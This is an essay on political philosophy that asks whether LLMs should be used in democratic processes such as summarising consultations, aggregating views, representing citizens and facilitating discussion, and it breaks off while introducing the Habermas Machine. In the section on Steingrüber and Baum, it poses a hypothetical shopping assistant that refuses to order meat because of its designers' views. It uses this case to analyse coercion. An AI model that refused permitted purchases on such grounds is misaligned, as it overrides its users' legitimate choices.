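# Should LLMs be used to promote the non-instrumental values of democracy?

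## Reasons to value democracy beyond its results

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines democracy as a way of making decisions for a whole group in which the members count as equals at some essential stage. This definition fits a family or a firm as well as a state. People usually defend democracy by pointing to its results, since democracies seem to avoid famine, grow richer and respect their citizens' rights more reliably than other regimes do. Many philosophers think that citizens under a wise and kindly dictator who delivered the same goods would still lack something worth having, though these philosophers disagree about what it is.

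The disagreement now matters in practice. Since early 2023, researchers have been testing large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind today's chatbots, on democratic tasks such as summarising what citizens write to a ministry, drafting statements that opposed groups might both accept, moderating discussions, and predicting how an absent citizen would vote. Such a tool could improve decisions while damaging whatever else makes democracy valuable, or do the reverse. Nobody can tell which without some account of what else makes democracy valuable.

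An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable settings. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, give the standard account of how developers build one. They convert vast amounts of text into tokens (words or pieces of words, represented as numbers) and train the network to predict hidden tokens, usually the next one in a sequence, correcting its settings along the way. They then fine-tune it with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that score well, until the model can summarise a document or hold a conversation while keeping to rules of behaviour. Since about 2024, developers have also trained the strongest models to do extra computation before answering a question. An LLM is therefore a general tool for reading and writing that anyone who can type an instruction can use. For politics,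 an important difference from a vote count is that the same request can yield different answers, because the software usually picks each token with some randomness, and that no one can check the path from input to output as an observer can recount ballots.

### Means, ends and parts

Suppose a town could choose its bus routes by leaving the decision to a transport engineer, drawing one of the workable plans at random, or holding a vote, and that all three methods would produce the same routes. Does the vote add anything?

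Something has instrumental value because of what it brings about, as a bus has value because it gets people to work. It has non-instrumental value if it is worth having apart from what it brings about. To ask fairly whether a vote on bus routes has non-instrumental value, we have to compare it with a procedure that produces the same routes and the same side effects. A vote might leave residents better informed about transport, or more willing to accept the loss of their stop, but these are also results, so they count towards its instrumental value.

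Ziliotti (2020), in *Democracy's Value*, distinguishes between forms of non-instrumental value. Some things, such as friendship, are good in themselves. Someone who likes a person only for the favours they do is not a friend. Other things are good because they are parts of something good. Each marcher in the 1963 March on Washington mattered as a part of the march, which is different from causing it. Only some parts are essential. The march would have gone ahead if one marcher had stayed at home sick, but Ziliotti thinks it would not have been the same march without Martin Luther King.

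A philosopher who denies that voting is merely a means can claim that it is good in itself or that it is part of something good, such as a society of equals. Both claims are non-instrumental, but critics can challenge them in different ways. For example, a critic of the second claim can ask whether a society of equals could exist without voting, which may be a question for historians and economists as much as for philosophers.

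Instrumentalists reject both claims. Richard Arneson, whom Ziliotti quotes, calls democracy a "tool or instrument". He argues that power over other people must be justified by those people's own interests or rights, so outcomes are the only test of who should hold it. If the engineer would draw better routes, an instrumentalist has no reason to regret losing the vote. Kapelner (2021) points out in *Ruling together* that someone who values a thing only as a tool has no reason to keep it once a better one comes along, and that possible replacements for democracy include rule by experts and, more speculatively, rule by algorithm.

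### Equal standing

One answer to the instrumentalist is that a vote, unlike an order, treats the residents as equals. The American philosopher Thomas Christiano argues for this from fairly modest premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays out. People disagree about how to arrange the life they share. Their judgements about people's interests, including their own, are biased and often wrong. And they have an interest not only in being treated as equals but also in being able to *see* that they are.

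The engineer may weigh every district's needs perfectly, but residents on the east side who suspect that the routes favour the west have no way to check. They can see only that one person's judgement settled the matter and theirs did not. An equal vote, by contrast, is something they can see. Christiano calls this ideal public equality. Ziliotti classes his view among those on which democracy is good in itself, because Christiano holds that an equal say is political equality, rather than a means of producing it.

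Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff base democracy's value on how citizens relate to one another, an approach philosophers call relational equality. Kolodny argues that political decisions are backed by force, and that control over force is "the power that usually determines the distribution of other powers". People with more of this control are therefore social superiors, somewhat like members of a higher caste. On his view, democracy is itself part of having a society without such ranks. Viehoff uses friendship as his model. Friends have to decide what to do together, and the friendship suffers if one of them always decides by having more power. Citizens who follow the result of an equal vote can coordinate on common rules without anyone deciding in that way.

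The equality argument is rather weak when applied to bus routes. Teachers direct pupils and captains direct teams, and few people regard either as a caste system. Ziliotti replies that power over a whole society seems to work differently, since those who hold it often come to regard everyone else as inferior. That is plausible for policing and taxation, but less so for bus routes. The argument gets stronger as the decision becomes more important, which is relevant to experiments that test new democratic tools on harmless questions.

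Ziliotti also argues that Kolodny needs evidence if the claim is that societies cannot in practice achieve equal social relations without equal political power. Economists who study falling inequality in Latin America credit public transfers and schooling without singling out political equality. As Ziliotti concedes, this doesn't settle much, because those economists were studying incomes, not social rank. Still, the constituent claim is partly empirical, and its defenders have offered little evidence for that part.

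The lottery is a harder case than the engineer for the view that democracy matters because it avoids unequal power. When the town draws its routes by lot, nobody's judgement outranks anybody else's and nobody has more power than anyone else. If the whole point of democracy were to avoid unequal power, the lottery would do as well as a vote. Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, argue more generally that one way to get rid of objectionable political power is for no one to have any, and that this can't be the full realisation of democracy. Kolodny accepts at least a closely related consequence. He holds that, because the dead are nobody's superiors, a rigid constitution written by people long dead poses no essential threat to democratic values.

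### Self-rule and authorisation

Several philosophers think democracy's remaining value lies in the fact that the residents decide when there is a vote, but not when the drum is used. Part of that value is authorisation, meaning citizens' control over those who act in their name, which includes holding them to account. A town official has to sign the bus contracts and move the stops. After a vote, that official is carrying out the residents' decision, and if the official does something else, the residents can complain and remove those responsible.

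The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit explains why such control matters even when officials behave well. He argues that a person is free only if nobody holds unchecked power to interfere in their life, which he calls domination, and that democratic institutions keep the state from holding such power. An engineer with unchecked power could have scrapped the hospital route on a whim, so for the residents, getting the right routes was a matter of luck.

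All three methods yield the same routes, but control depends partly on what would have happened in other circumstances. If the residents had wanted a night bus, the vote would have produced one. The engineer's order would have stayed the same, and the drum's result would have changed only by chance. Nicholas Southwood makes a similar point about empires. A "hands-off" imperial power may leave a people to govern itself, yet the arrangement still seems deeply undemocratic. Southwood explains this by saying that self-rule depends on what would happen in certain other circumstances as well as on what actually happens.

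Pettit values self-government because it protects people from something bad. Lovett and Zuehl argue for a more positive value, using a thought experiment in which a country replaces its legislature with an algorithm from a reliable deity. The algorithm takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. Everyone is now equally powerless, so there is no inequality of power. Coercion is plausibly a relation between agents, so the algorithm does not coerce anyone either. Lovett and Zuehl grant that a society as unjust as today's would have weighty reasons to make the switch, but they think it would lose autonomy, the good of being the author of one's own life. People want to choose their partner and their work rather than have a lottery assign them, even if the lottery would give them good ones. Self-government extends the same good to the parts of life that people share.

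One objection is that a resident who votes on bus routes doesn't decide the result in the way they decide on a career, because they have one say among thousands and the result would almost certainly have been the same without their vote. Lovett and Zuehl reply that a vote for the winning plan still helps cause its victory, just as one push among many helps move a car. They also argue that authorship can be shared. Two people who paint a house blue together are joint authors of its colour, though neither controls it alone, if each aims that they paint it together, plans to do a share that fits with the other's, and would carry on only as long as the other does. They argue that citizens can stand in the same relation to their laws, and that a country's large size doesn't rule this out in principle.

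The resident who voted for the losing plan is a hard case, because it is odd to call someone a joint author of routes they campaigned against. Lovett and Zuehl accept that deep disagreement impairs joint authorship but deny that it abolishes it. They add conditions that make joint authorship harder to achieve. Citizens' aims have to be authentically their own, so people manipulated into their convictions are poor candidates. Voters who know very little, or who bend the evidence to flatter their party, have less joint authorship. The aims also have to bring about the result in the normal way. If a third party kept arranging the world so that the residents' wishes came true, the residents might well not count as authors of the result. A machine that guessed what bus routes people wanted and then delivered them would have the same problem, however accurate its guesses.

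### Taking part, and serving one another

Equality requires that every resident be able to vote, but it is much less clear that it requires anyone to do so, since nobody becomes my master by voting while I stay at home. The separate value of participation lies in actually taking part. Lazar and Manuali trace it from Aristotle to two more recent defenders, Stephen Macedo, who gave it a place within liberalism, and Richard Dagger, who writes in the republican tradition of civic self-government. On these views, being active in politics is part of what it means for a person's life to go well, and democratic institutions are necessary to put that good within everyone's reach.

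For Macedo and Dagger, exercising civic virtue is good in itself. A resident gains this good by reading the proposals, arguing at the meeting and voting, whichever routes win, but misses it by delegating all this to somebody else, even if the delegate votes impeccably. John Stuart Mill makes a different claim, that having a share in power makes people more active and more thoughtful. His claim is about effects on character, and a good enough school might have the same effects.

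The usual objection to valuing political participation for its own sake is that politics takes time, and a society in which everyone gave it the attention it deserves would neglect many other things. Many admirable lives also involve hardly any politics. These are reasons not to treat participation as a duty or as the centre of every good life. But they are compatible with the more modest view that political activity is one good among several, and that people who never get a real chance at it are missing something.

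Kapelner thinks that arguments from equality and from autonomy both fail to support a strong enough commitment to democracy, and *Mutual Service as the Relational Value of Democracy* (2022) argues against relational equality again. Kapelner proposes instead that democracy lets citizens act for one another's good. People in modern societies depend heavily on strangers, and the rules they live under shape how they are affected by that dependence. When citizens make the rules together, each helps establish justice for the others, whereas under a benevolent ruler they would only receive it. For example, a car owner who votes for a night bus because hospital cleaners need it is acting for the cleaners' good, and would have had no part in helping them if a ruler had ordered the same bus. Kapelner considers this relationship, in which citizens serve each other, valuable in itself.

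This idea captures something that equality leaves out, since a town can count votes equally while every resident votes for the stop nearest home. But it seems to depend on how people vote as well as on whether they may vote. If most of them think only of their own stop, it is hard to see much service in their voting.

### Whether the value survives bad results

People can accept these reasons without thinking that democracy always outweighs other concerns. Kapelner allows that other concerns can outweigh it in an emergency. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson goes further and, as Lazar and Manuali summarise her position, holds that democracy has non-instrumental value only if it also has instrumental value. If the town's votes kept producing routes that nobody could use, then on this view the voting would lose its non-instrumental value too.

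The bus example shows how this view differs from instrumentalism, though the two can sound alike. When all three methods produce equally good routes, the condition is met, and Anderson can say that the vote adds something, while an instrumentalist has to say that it adds nothing.

Eric Beerbohm, another political philosopher, makes an observation that lends some support to Anderson's view. If democracy were good in itself, we would expect an atrocious law to seem a little less bad for having passed democratically, but it often seems worse. Christiano answers that an assembly that votes to strip some citizens of their equality no longer expresses equality, so there is nothing left to admire. Ziliotti finds this answer unsatisfactory, because limiting in advance what the assembly may decide takes power away from the members who would have voted for the forbidden option. Anderson's conditional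 view explains Beerbohm's observation more easily. It also implies that if a tool for democracy drew thousands more people into a decision but made the decision bad enough, its makers could not simply count the added participation as a gain.

### Deliberation and the two public spheres

Suppose the majority votes to cut the hospital line and offers no reason. Even though everyone had an equal say, the patients who now have to walk may feel that their neighbours owe them an explanation. Deliberative democrats think a vote gets much of its authority from deliberation, the exchange of reasons among people who must live with a decision and are open to changing their minds.

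A law binds even those who disagree with it. Many defenders of public justification hold that forcing a rule on free and equal people respects them only if the rule comes with reasons they could accept. In the most influential version of this idea, from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a law is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a properly constituted process of discussion. Joshua Cohen, drawing on Habermas and John Rawls, asks citizens to justify laws to each other with mutually acceptable reasons. Someone who wants a bus route might accept the objection that "the road is too narrow for a bus and a bicycle," but not "I would rather not have buses on my street." Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson extend the idea to compromise, which they defend on grounds of mutual respect and reciprocity as well as convenience.

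The standing objection to both Cohen and Habermas is that people still disagree after even the most careful discussion. One reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to settle for less than full consensus. Citizens might agree on which reasons count but differ over their weight. For example, they might all accept that both cost and disabled access matter to a bus plan, but disagree about which matters more. Christiano is unconvinced. He argues that if people must hold back their deepest convictions because others could reasonably reject them, they end up living under rules that fall short of their own standards. He sees no reason why this is less of an imposition than making the others live under rules they could reasonably reject.

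Deliberative democrats value giving reasons both as a way to better decisions and as good in itself. John Dewey valued public discussion because it uncovers needs and troubles that experts would miss, and Gutmann and Thompson, with others, argue that debate can improve people's views about justice. These are claims about results and could be tested. Deliberative democrats also see giving reasons as part of treating someone as an equal. On this view, the patients on the hospital line were due an explanation even if no explanation could have changed a single vote. Lazar and Manuali find a similar value in changes of mind. They argue that seeing a question from an opponent's side, and shifting one's view through an exchange with that person, is valuable apart from any improvement in the view. Some critics doubt that more deliberation is the right aim.

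David Estlund tries to combine fairness with good results. He argues that fairness can't be all that matters, because then a coin toss would be as good as an election, which hardly anyone believes. He therefore requires democratic procedures to do better than chance at finding good decisions, and their justification to be acceptable to all reasonable citizens. On that view, the town was right to prefer the ballot to the lottery drum partly because the ballot would have produced better routes in most years.

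Habermas also offers a two-track model of where deliberation happens. The formal public sphere consists of the official bodies and procedures through which binding decisions are debated and made, such as legislatures, agencies, courts and, in the town's case, the council and the ballot. The informal public sphere consists of the unofficial discussion, media and association through which citizens form opinions and hold leaders to account. In the town, this includes the local paper, the riders' association and complaints at the bus stop. Habermas calls this communication "wild" because nobody coordinates it from the centre, and he holds that the legitimacy of law depends on how the two tracks connect.

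Equality and authorisation matter most on the formal track, where decisions are binding. Participation and the exchange of reasons can flourish on either track. Lazar and Manuali, who judge LLMs against six democratic values, conclude mainly on this basis that LLMs should be kept well clear of formal decision-making but used to strengthen the informal public sphere. The two tracks are not always easy to separate. In a public consultation, for example, citizens contribute from the informal side, but officials read their submissions to make a binding decision.

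## The case for protecting non-instrumental values when LLMs are used

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Lorenzo Manuali of the University of Michigan have worked out in some detail which democratic tasks people should and shouldn't give to LLMs. They posted their paper, *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, in October 2024, revised it in May 2025, and published the latest version in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2026, with the same conclusion. They surveyed the research in mid-2024, so the projects they assess mostly used GPT-4 or models of its generation. Technology companies that critics accuse of damaging democracy paid for many of these projects. Lazar and Manuali set that worry aside and ask whether the projects would serve democracy if everyone involved meant well.

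### Four uses and six values

The projects that Lazar and Manuali reviewed give an LLM one or more of four jobs: summarising, aggregating, representing and facilitating.

Summarising is the simplest democratic use of LLMs. A government that invites comments on a proposal may receive far more text than its officials can read, and an LLM can condense it. The Recursive Public project, which built on a Taiwanese scheme for feeding public opinion into policy, used summaries to set an agenda. Participants posted short statements on Polis, an online platform where people vote anonymously on each other's statements. An LLM condensed the arguments and grouped similar ones, a second tool plotted them on a map, and the participants ended up with a list of priorities for AI policy.

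Aggregating means turning many opinions into a few statements that stand for the group. An ordinary vote can only compare options already on the ballot, whereas an LLM can write new ones. Generative Social Choice used GPT-4 to read participants' statements and survey answers, propose statements that it predicted would win wider support, and estimate how each person would rate them. The goal was a proportional list, in which any group of participants that was large enough and agreed strongly enough would find a statement it liked. In a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

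An LLM represents a citizen when it predicts what that person would choose and the prediction is used in place of their own choice. One team trained models for this purpose on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election. An LLM facilitates when it runs a discussion. Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, used an LLM to question focus groups in a chatroom, follow up on their answers and draft policy ideas, which the participants then voted on.

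These jobs overlap. As Lazar and Manuali point out, summarizing always involves selection, and a summary that reduces everything to a single output is a decision procedure. An official who asks for the three main points in ten thousand comments may be letting the software determine which comments count.

Lazar and Manuali judge the four uses against six values. Equality, authorisation and participation are non-instrumental, and the other three are instrumental. Conciliation means getting people with opposed interests to accept outcomes and find compromises. A vote on bus routes achieves this if the losers ride the new buses instead of blocking the road. Preference transformation is a change in people's political views that comes from engaging with one another. It happens in the debate before the vote if a car owner comes to see why hospital cleaners need a night bus. Collective intelligence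 is a group's capacity to reach better decisions by pooling what its members know. The debate draws on it if someone mentions that the proposed terminus floods every winter.

### The argument in steps

Lazar and Manuali's reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. Democratic institutions serve non-instrumental values as well as instrumental ones.
2. Some parts of the democratic process have non-instrumental value because citizens do them themselves.
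3. If software does one of those parts in the citizens' place, that value disappears, however good the output.
4. Citizens today have unequal power and resources and disagree deeply about morality and politics. In practice, they can reconcile their interests and values only through procedures that are fair and transparent.
5. LLMs that work inside formal decision-making tend either to take over the parts that citizens should do themselves or to replace transparent procedures with opaque ones.
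6. So governments should keep LLMs well clear of formal decision-making.
7. Healthy democracy also needs an informal public sphere, where LLMs can help citizens find information, form groups and hold leaders to account without deciding anything on anyone's behalf.
8. So people can use LLMs to strengthen the informal public sphere.

The case for keeping LLMs out of formal decisions consists of two arguments. Steps 2 and 3 are based on non-instrumental value. Step 4 is based on conciliation, which is an instrumental benefit, so people could accept it even if they thought voting had no value of its own. Step 4 also depends on how unequal and divided a society is. If the members of a housing cooperative were equally well off and mostly agreed, they could let an LLM pick a compromise paint colour with little risk of conflict.

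The weakest step in the argument is from the uses that Lazar and Manuali examine to the conclusion that LLMs should be kept "well clear" of formal institutions. Much of the work inside those institutions was never the citizens' to do. Clerks translate bills, check cross-references and sort letters by subject. If an LLM sorts the letters instead, no citizen loses an activity that was valuable because citizens did it. The change might still threaten transparency, but only if the sorting affects the result in a way that people can't check. The argument therefore better supports a narrower rule, which would keep LLMs out of the places where citizens have their say or where somebody decides the outcome.

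### Where deliberation and information belong

Lazar and Manuali class preference transformation as instrumental, yet they also say that engaging directly with one's opponents is valuable in its own right. These claims can both hold, because one can value the change in preferences as a means and the exchange for its own sake. Suppose the car owner and a hospital cleaner argue about the night bus for an hour, and the car owner is persuaded. A good leaflet might also have changed the car owner's vote, but it couldn't have given the two of them an hour of taking each other's objections seriously.

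The exchange is harder to place among the six values. It might count as participation, since arguing with neighbours is a way of taking part in politics, or as equality, since giving someone reasons is a way of treating them as an equal. If it is placed under an instrumental heading, people deciding what to automate can easily overlook it. If an LLM persuaded the car owner in a private chat, a study that measured only opinions would record a success, even though the exchange that Lazar and Manuali value had not taken place.

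Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, weigh this trade-off for a tool they call an AI Reflector, which would help people think through an issue privately and then combine their views. They accept that its users would reflect individually but not persuade one another. They rate citizens' assemblies, whose members meet over several weekends and claim joint authorship of their proposals, as clearly better for collective agency. But members who have bonded may also agree in order to fit in, and Revel and Pénigaud think private reflection guards against this better.

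Information differs from deliberation. Lazar and Manuali treat it as a precondition of healthy democracy, so its value is instrumental, but it serves things that have non-instrumental value. Someone who signs a contract in a language they can't read has hardly authorised anything, and a resident who votes on bus routes without knowing where they go is in a similar position. Whether the information is accurate and the resident understands it matters much more than who or what supplied it, since nobody loses a civic good when a machine explains the route map instead of a librarian. Step 3 therefore gives an objection to a chatbot that argues in voters' place, but not to one that informs them.

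In practice, informing and arguing overlap, because judging information is part of forming an opinion. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that AI should reduce the effort of getting information but not the effort of understanding other people's perspectives and revising one's beliefs, since that slow work gives deliberation its democratic value. They also warn that people who let an LLM form their opinions may become worse at reasoning independently. By their standard, a chatbot may list the arguments about the night bus but should not tell a resident what to conclude.

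### Values as limits and values as goals

Someone who values a friendship won't send an assistant to the friend's wedding in their place. Valuing the friendship limits what they can delegate, but it doesn't imply that they should make as many friends as possible, much less that they should let down one friend to gain two.

The non-instrumental values of democracy might limit what governments may automate, or they might be goals that people should use LLMs to promote. Lazar and Manuali's argument about formal decisions supports only the limits, because it would be sound even if no LLM ever made anybody more equal or more active. Their argument about the informal public sphere comes closer to supporting the goal, but it mainly shows that LLMs *can* help. To show that people *should* use them to promote these values, one would also need to show that having more of these values is better, that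 LLMs promote them outside trials, and that the money wouldn't do more good if spent on, say, local newspapers.

The difference matters in practice. Suppose a council lets an LLM settle a hundred small disputes a year about parking bays, and residents use the time saved to hold proper meetings about a new school. If participation is a goal, this could be worthwhile, since residents take part in more politics than before and on a more important subject. If participation is a limit, the people who live beside the parking bays have lost their say over them, and better meetings about the school don't make up for that. Most people would probably accept this exchange for parking bays but refuse it for policing, so even if the values are limits, they seem to get stricter as the stakes rise.

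The three values also differ in whether they act as limits or goals. Authorisation is mostly a limit, because extra control over one official doesn't make up for having none over another. Participation looks more like a goal. If being active in politics is part of a good life, each additional person who gets a real chance at it benefits, and an LLM that turns a shy resident's spoken complaint into a clear letter does some good. Equality seems to be both. An equal vote is a strict requirement, but people's voices don't carry equal weight in the informal public sphere, and confident, educated people with free evenings dominate most meetings. Reducing that advantage is a sensible aim even though nobody could eliminate it.

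Enríquez and colleagues openly treat these values as goals. They accept Lazar and Manuali's division between formal and informal uses but want "positive requirements" for AI systems as well as constraints against harm. Their four requirements are to preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, include everyone equally, and augment citizens' activity instead of replacing it. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members. LLMs could let many more people take part by prompting them to reflect, condensing their contributions and moderating their discussions at little extra cost per person.

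Much of Enríquez and colleagues' case, though, rests on results. They point to falling trust in government, rising hostility between parties, and research in which people who deliberated learned more and became more willing to accept decisions they disliked. They also remark that an AI might produce agreement without the "civic learning" that makes agreement valuable, but that learning is itself a kind of result. An instrumentalist could therefore support most of their programme. They also say that the evidence shows its components working in carefully designed settings but doesn't show that they work reliably elsewhere.

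They add that the real choice is between AI designed for deliberation and AI designed to hold people's attention. This helps the case for goals, since an ordinary social media feed is easy to improve on. But a well-designed forum without AI is also an option, and they acknowledge that such forums can support productive discussion at a modest scale.

### If the machine decided better

Instrumentalists such as Arneson doubt that democracy has any non-instrumental values to protect. Steven Wall argues that the ideal of political equality cannot justify anything on its own. Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people who know more, partly by arguing that citizens have a right to competent government, much as a defendant has a right to a jury that has listened to the evidence.

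Their objection is uncomfortable when applied to AI. Suppose an LLM could set a health budget so well that a thousand fewer patients died each year. A citizen who wants to keep the old procedure because taking part in it belongs to the good life is asking sick people to make sacrifices for that good. Institutions would also face pressure to hand over the decision, whatever philosophers concluded. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns of significant pressure to replace human decision-makers with AI where the outcomes look better from many perspectives. On this account, competition could force even reluctant companies to go along, and law will become a key mechanism for enforcing any commitment to human participation.

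Instrumentalists can oppose rule by AI too. A chapter by Bertsou and colleagues in the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares AI with rule by human experts. Both are meant to produce efficient decisions based on evidence, but AI can make public decisions harder to understand, question and hold to account. Unaccountable power tends to produce bad decisions eventually, so this concern is partly about results. To find out whether anything besides results is at stake, we need a case like the bus routes, where the results are the same either way.

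Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955) can help test whether democracy has non-instrumental value. In the story, a supercomputer called Multivac chooses a single "voter of the year", interviews that person briefly, and then decides who will govern. Revel and Pénigaud use Multivac to ask why a sophisticated AI system shouldn't replace voting. The test is sharper if we suppose that the machine always produces exactly the policies that citizens would have reached by debating and voting, and that citizens therefore stop doing both. An instrumentalist should be pleased, because the policies are the same and citizens have more free time. Anyone who thinks that something has been lost seems committed to the view that citizens' own activity has value apart from the policies.

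Instrumentalists can answer that the sense of loss is really distrust. People find it difficult to imagine a machine that stays reliable forever, so they may be reacting to the failure they expect. Even if the sense of loss is genuine, the test doesn't measure how much has been lost, and a value that decides the choice when the policies are identical might count for little against a thousand lives.

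Revel and Pénigaud defend voting against Multivac in three ways. First, they argue that consent to political power has to be informed, so the rules for transferring power must be obvious to everyone, and everyone must know that they are. Counting votes meets this standard, but a language model weighs its inputs in ways that nobody can interpret. Second, they argue that citizens must share control equally and be able to hold decision-makers accountable. An LLM will produce a plausible justification for almost anything, has no commitment to the principles it cites, and faces no consequences for getting them wrong. Third, they argue that citizens normally grant authority conditionally and can withdraw it. If everyone believed that a system was far wiser than they were, no one would feel qualified to object, and citizens would stop seeing themselves as people whose claims carry weight.

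These replies aren't equally strong against a machine that works perfectly. The objection about interpretability would no longer apply if engineers learned to build a system that anyone could check. A government could address accountability by making a minister answer for the machine's decisions, although a minister who can't explain a decision can do little more than apologise for it. The reply about deference is the strongest because it gains force as the machine improves. People have fewer reasons to challenge a machine with a better record, so they get less practice at challenging decisions in general.

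Another response is to question whether the thought experiment describes anything definite. Revel and Pénigaud argue that there is no pre-existing collective will for a machine to discover. People may vote one way in secret and another in public, and neither answer is more real than the other. Even fixed preferences don't determine a single collective choice. They give the example of seven voters choosing among options *a*, *b* and *c*. Four rank them *a*, *b*, *c*; two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*; and one ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. If the option with the most first places wins, *a* wins with four. The Borda count instead gives each option two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Option *a* then gets 8 points, while *b* gets 9 (4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1) and wins. Both rules treat the voters equally. A machine that knew every preference perfectly would still have to pick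 a rule, and with preferences like these, that choice determines the winner.

An instrumentalist can instead say that the machine should aim at justice rather than the citizens' will. This avoids the problem with the voting rules, but citizens who disagree about justice would then have no agreed way to tell whether the machine had succeeded.

Letting a machine govern while citizens go on debating for their own good, as a debating society does, would probably preserve less than it seems to. Macedo and Dagger value taking part in ruling, and these citizens would rule nothing. Some theorists think that people can't deliberate unless a decision depends on it, because deliberating means weighing up what to do. And if a machine made the rules, residents couldn't serve one another by making fair ones, which is what Kapelner values. Lazar and Manuali could make more use of this argument. Keeping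 LLMs away from binding decisions protects those decisions and also gives citizens a reason to take part in the informal public sphere at all.

None of this shows that citizens should decide everything. Where people agree on the aim and the remaining question is technical, such as how high a flood barrier has to be, democracies already rely on experts who answer to elected officials, and there would be a good case for giving some of that work to a demonstrably better machine. The non-instrumental values matter most when the question is which aims to pursue. The health budget raises technical questions, but somebody also has to decide how to weigh an extra year for an elderly patient against a better start for a premature baby.

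### How far non-instrumental reasons reach

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, the philosophers Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (2025) examine how much an argument of this kind can prove. They ask whether experts in ethics or the people affected should choose the rules that AI systems follow. People disagree about what the rules should be, and nobody can prove their own view correct, so whoever sets the rules lacks the simplest justification for imposing them. A democratic procedure is supposed to provide the missing justification.

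The non-instrumental worry is that without such a procedure some people will coerce others. Imagine a shopping assistant that refuses to order meat because its designers think eating meat is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum hold that this supports democratic control only if its defenders can establish four things:

- The rules of an AI system can coerce its users.
- Such coercion would be unjustified.
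- A democratic procedure would justify it.
- Leaving the choice to experts could not prevent the illegitimate coercion.

They find difficulties with all four. A user who can easily switch to another assistant, or walk to the butcher, is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket. Experts might also be able to justify overriding the user's choice with a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, which is to score each action by each moral theory, multiply every score by the probability that the theory is true, and choose the action with the highest total. Say there is a 70% chance that buying meat is fine, which scores 1, and a 30% chance that it is a serious wrong, which scores −5. Buying meat then totals 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8, which is worse than the 0 for not buying it, so the assistant should refuse. The user may well feel that this calculation is the wrong kind of justification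 for overriding their choice, even if it is reasonable, but a defender of democratic control has to explain why.

Democratic procedures have their own difficulties. They rest on moral assumptions, such as that everyone's vote should count equally, which some of the people affected might reasonably reject. People who disagree deeply may also agree on so little that somebody has to add further rules to make the AI system safe, which again raises the worry about coercion. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that in at least some settings the best approach may be to combine expert judgement and public input, with safeguards against any one AI system becoming unavoidable.

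Their analysis helps explain why the line between formal and informal uses matters. A resident who dislikes how an LLM handled a planning decision can't take the application to a different state. The first of the four claims, that people face coercion, is therefore easy to establish for binding decisions but harder for a chatbot with a dozen rivals. This supports Lazar and Manuali's division, though the reason, that people can stop using a chatbot, is unrelated to civic virtue. It also means that informal uses are safe only while there is real competition. If almost everyone got their political information from one company's model, that company's rules would start to look like something citizens ought to control.

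Even for binding decisions, the coercion argument doesn't justify a ban on using LLMs. It shows that power needs a justification, and Steingrüber and Baum's fourth claim is a reminder that there may be more than one way to justify it. A legislature could vote openly to use an LLM for a stated task, publish its instructions to the model, and guarantee every citizen an appeal to a human official. Anyone who thinks this is still not enough needs a further argument about the task itself. The coercion argument is also about preventing a wrong, so it supports limits on AI but gives no reason to build tools that help citizens deliberate.

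### Which objections would survive a perfect model

Lazar and Manuali themselves stress that LLMs are improving quickly. Some of their objections concern mistakes that better models might stop making, but others would apply even to a model that never misread a comment, always predicted people's views correctly and treated every speaker fairly.

| Use | Problems that a perfect model would solve | Problems that would remain |
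|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Errors and omissions in the summary | Selecting the main points can amount to deciding |
| Aggregating | Statements that misjudge what people would support | Losers have little reason to accept a result they can't check |
| Representing | Wrong predictions of a citizen's views | A citizen who delegates politics doesn't exercise civic virtue |
| Facilitating | Clumsy or slanted moderation | Talking to a machine may replace talking face to face |

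Objections based on performance can go out of date quickly. Revel and Pénigaud report that Generative Social Choice had to split its hundred participants into groups of at most twenty, because the model could take in only a limited amount of text at once. That was a fair criticism of the tool, but it matters much less now that models can take in more text.

Lazar and Manuali allow that civil servants who read thousands of submissions get tired, skip things and have biases, so an LLM that makes some errors might still be an improvement. But even a summary without errors loses information. In a project called Democratic Fine-Tuning, a chatbot interviewed each participant about a topic and then reduced the conversation to a few values. Lazar and Manuali object to how much this throws away. A better model could choose more fitting values, but any short list leaves out most of a conversation,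 and someone has to judge which omissions are acceptable.

The problem of opaque aggregation is difficult to classify. It would remain even with a perfectly accurate model, because the losing side couldn't verify that the model was accurate. But it would shrink if people could inspect the model's workings, so it isn't an objection to every possible AI system. Passengers can trust aeroplanes without understanding them because everyone can see when one crashes. A political procedure's record can't justify trust in the same way, because people disagree about which results were unfair.

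The design of an LLM facilitator mostly determines whether it threatens anything of non-instrumental value. Residents still argue with one another if the LLM only keeps order, but they lose that exchange if it interviews them one at a time and merges their answers, however skilfully it interviews them.

The non-instrumental objection to AI delegates becomes more pressing as they get better at representing people. As long as delegates often misjudge people's views, citizens have a practical reason to speak and vote for themselves. If the delegates' predictions became perfect, that reason would disappear, and the case for participating personally would depend entirely on whether it is worth the trouble for its own sake.

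## The Habermas Machine and AI-written statements of common ground

Google DeepMind has built a system that reads the opinions of a divided group and writes a statement that its members might all accept. It is called the Habermas Machine, after Habermas's idea that people who reason together under ideal conditions would come to agree. Its developers, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), tested it with 5,734 people in the UK in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, and it worked by most of their measures. But the group members never communicate directly with one another. The machine is therefore a good case for asking whether a tool can produce agreement while losing some of what makes agreement valuable.

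The designers modelled the Habermas Machine on a caucus mediator, who meets each party to a dispute in private and then proposes terms. It is meant to produce one statement for everybody, whereas Generative Social Choice, which also writes new statements, is meant to produce a list that covers the different camps.

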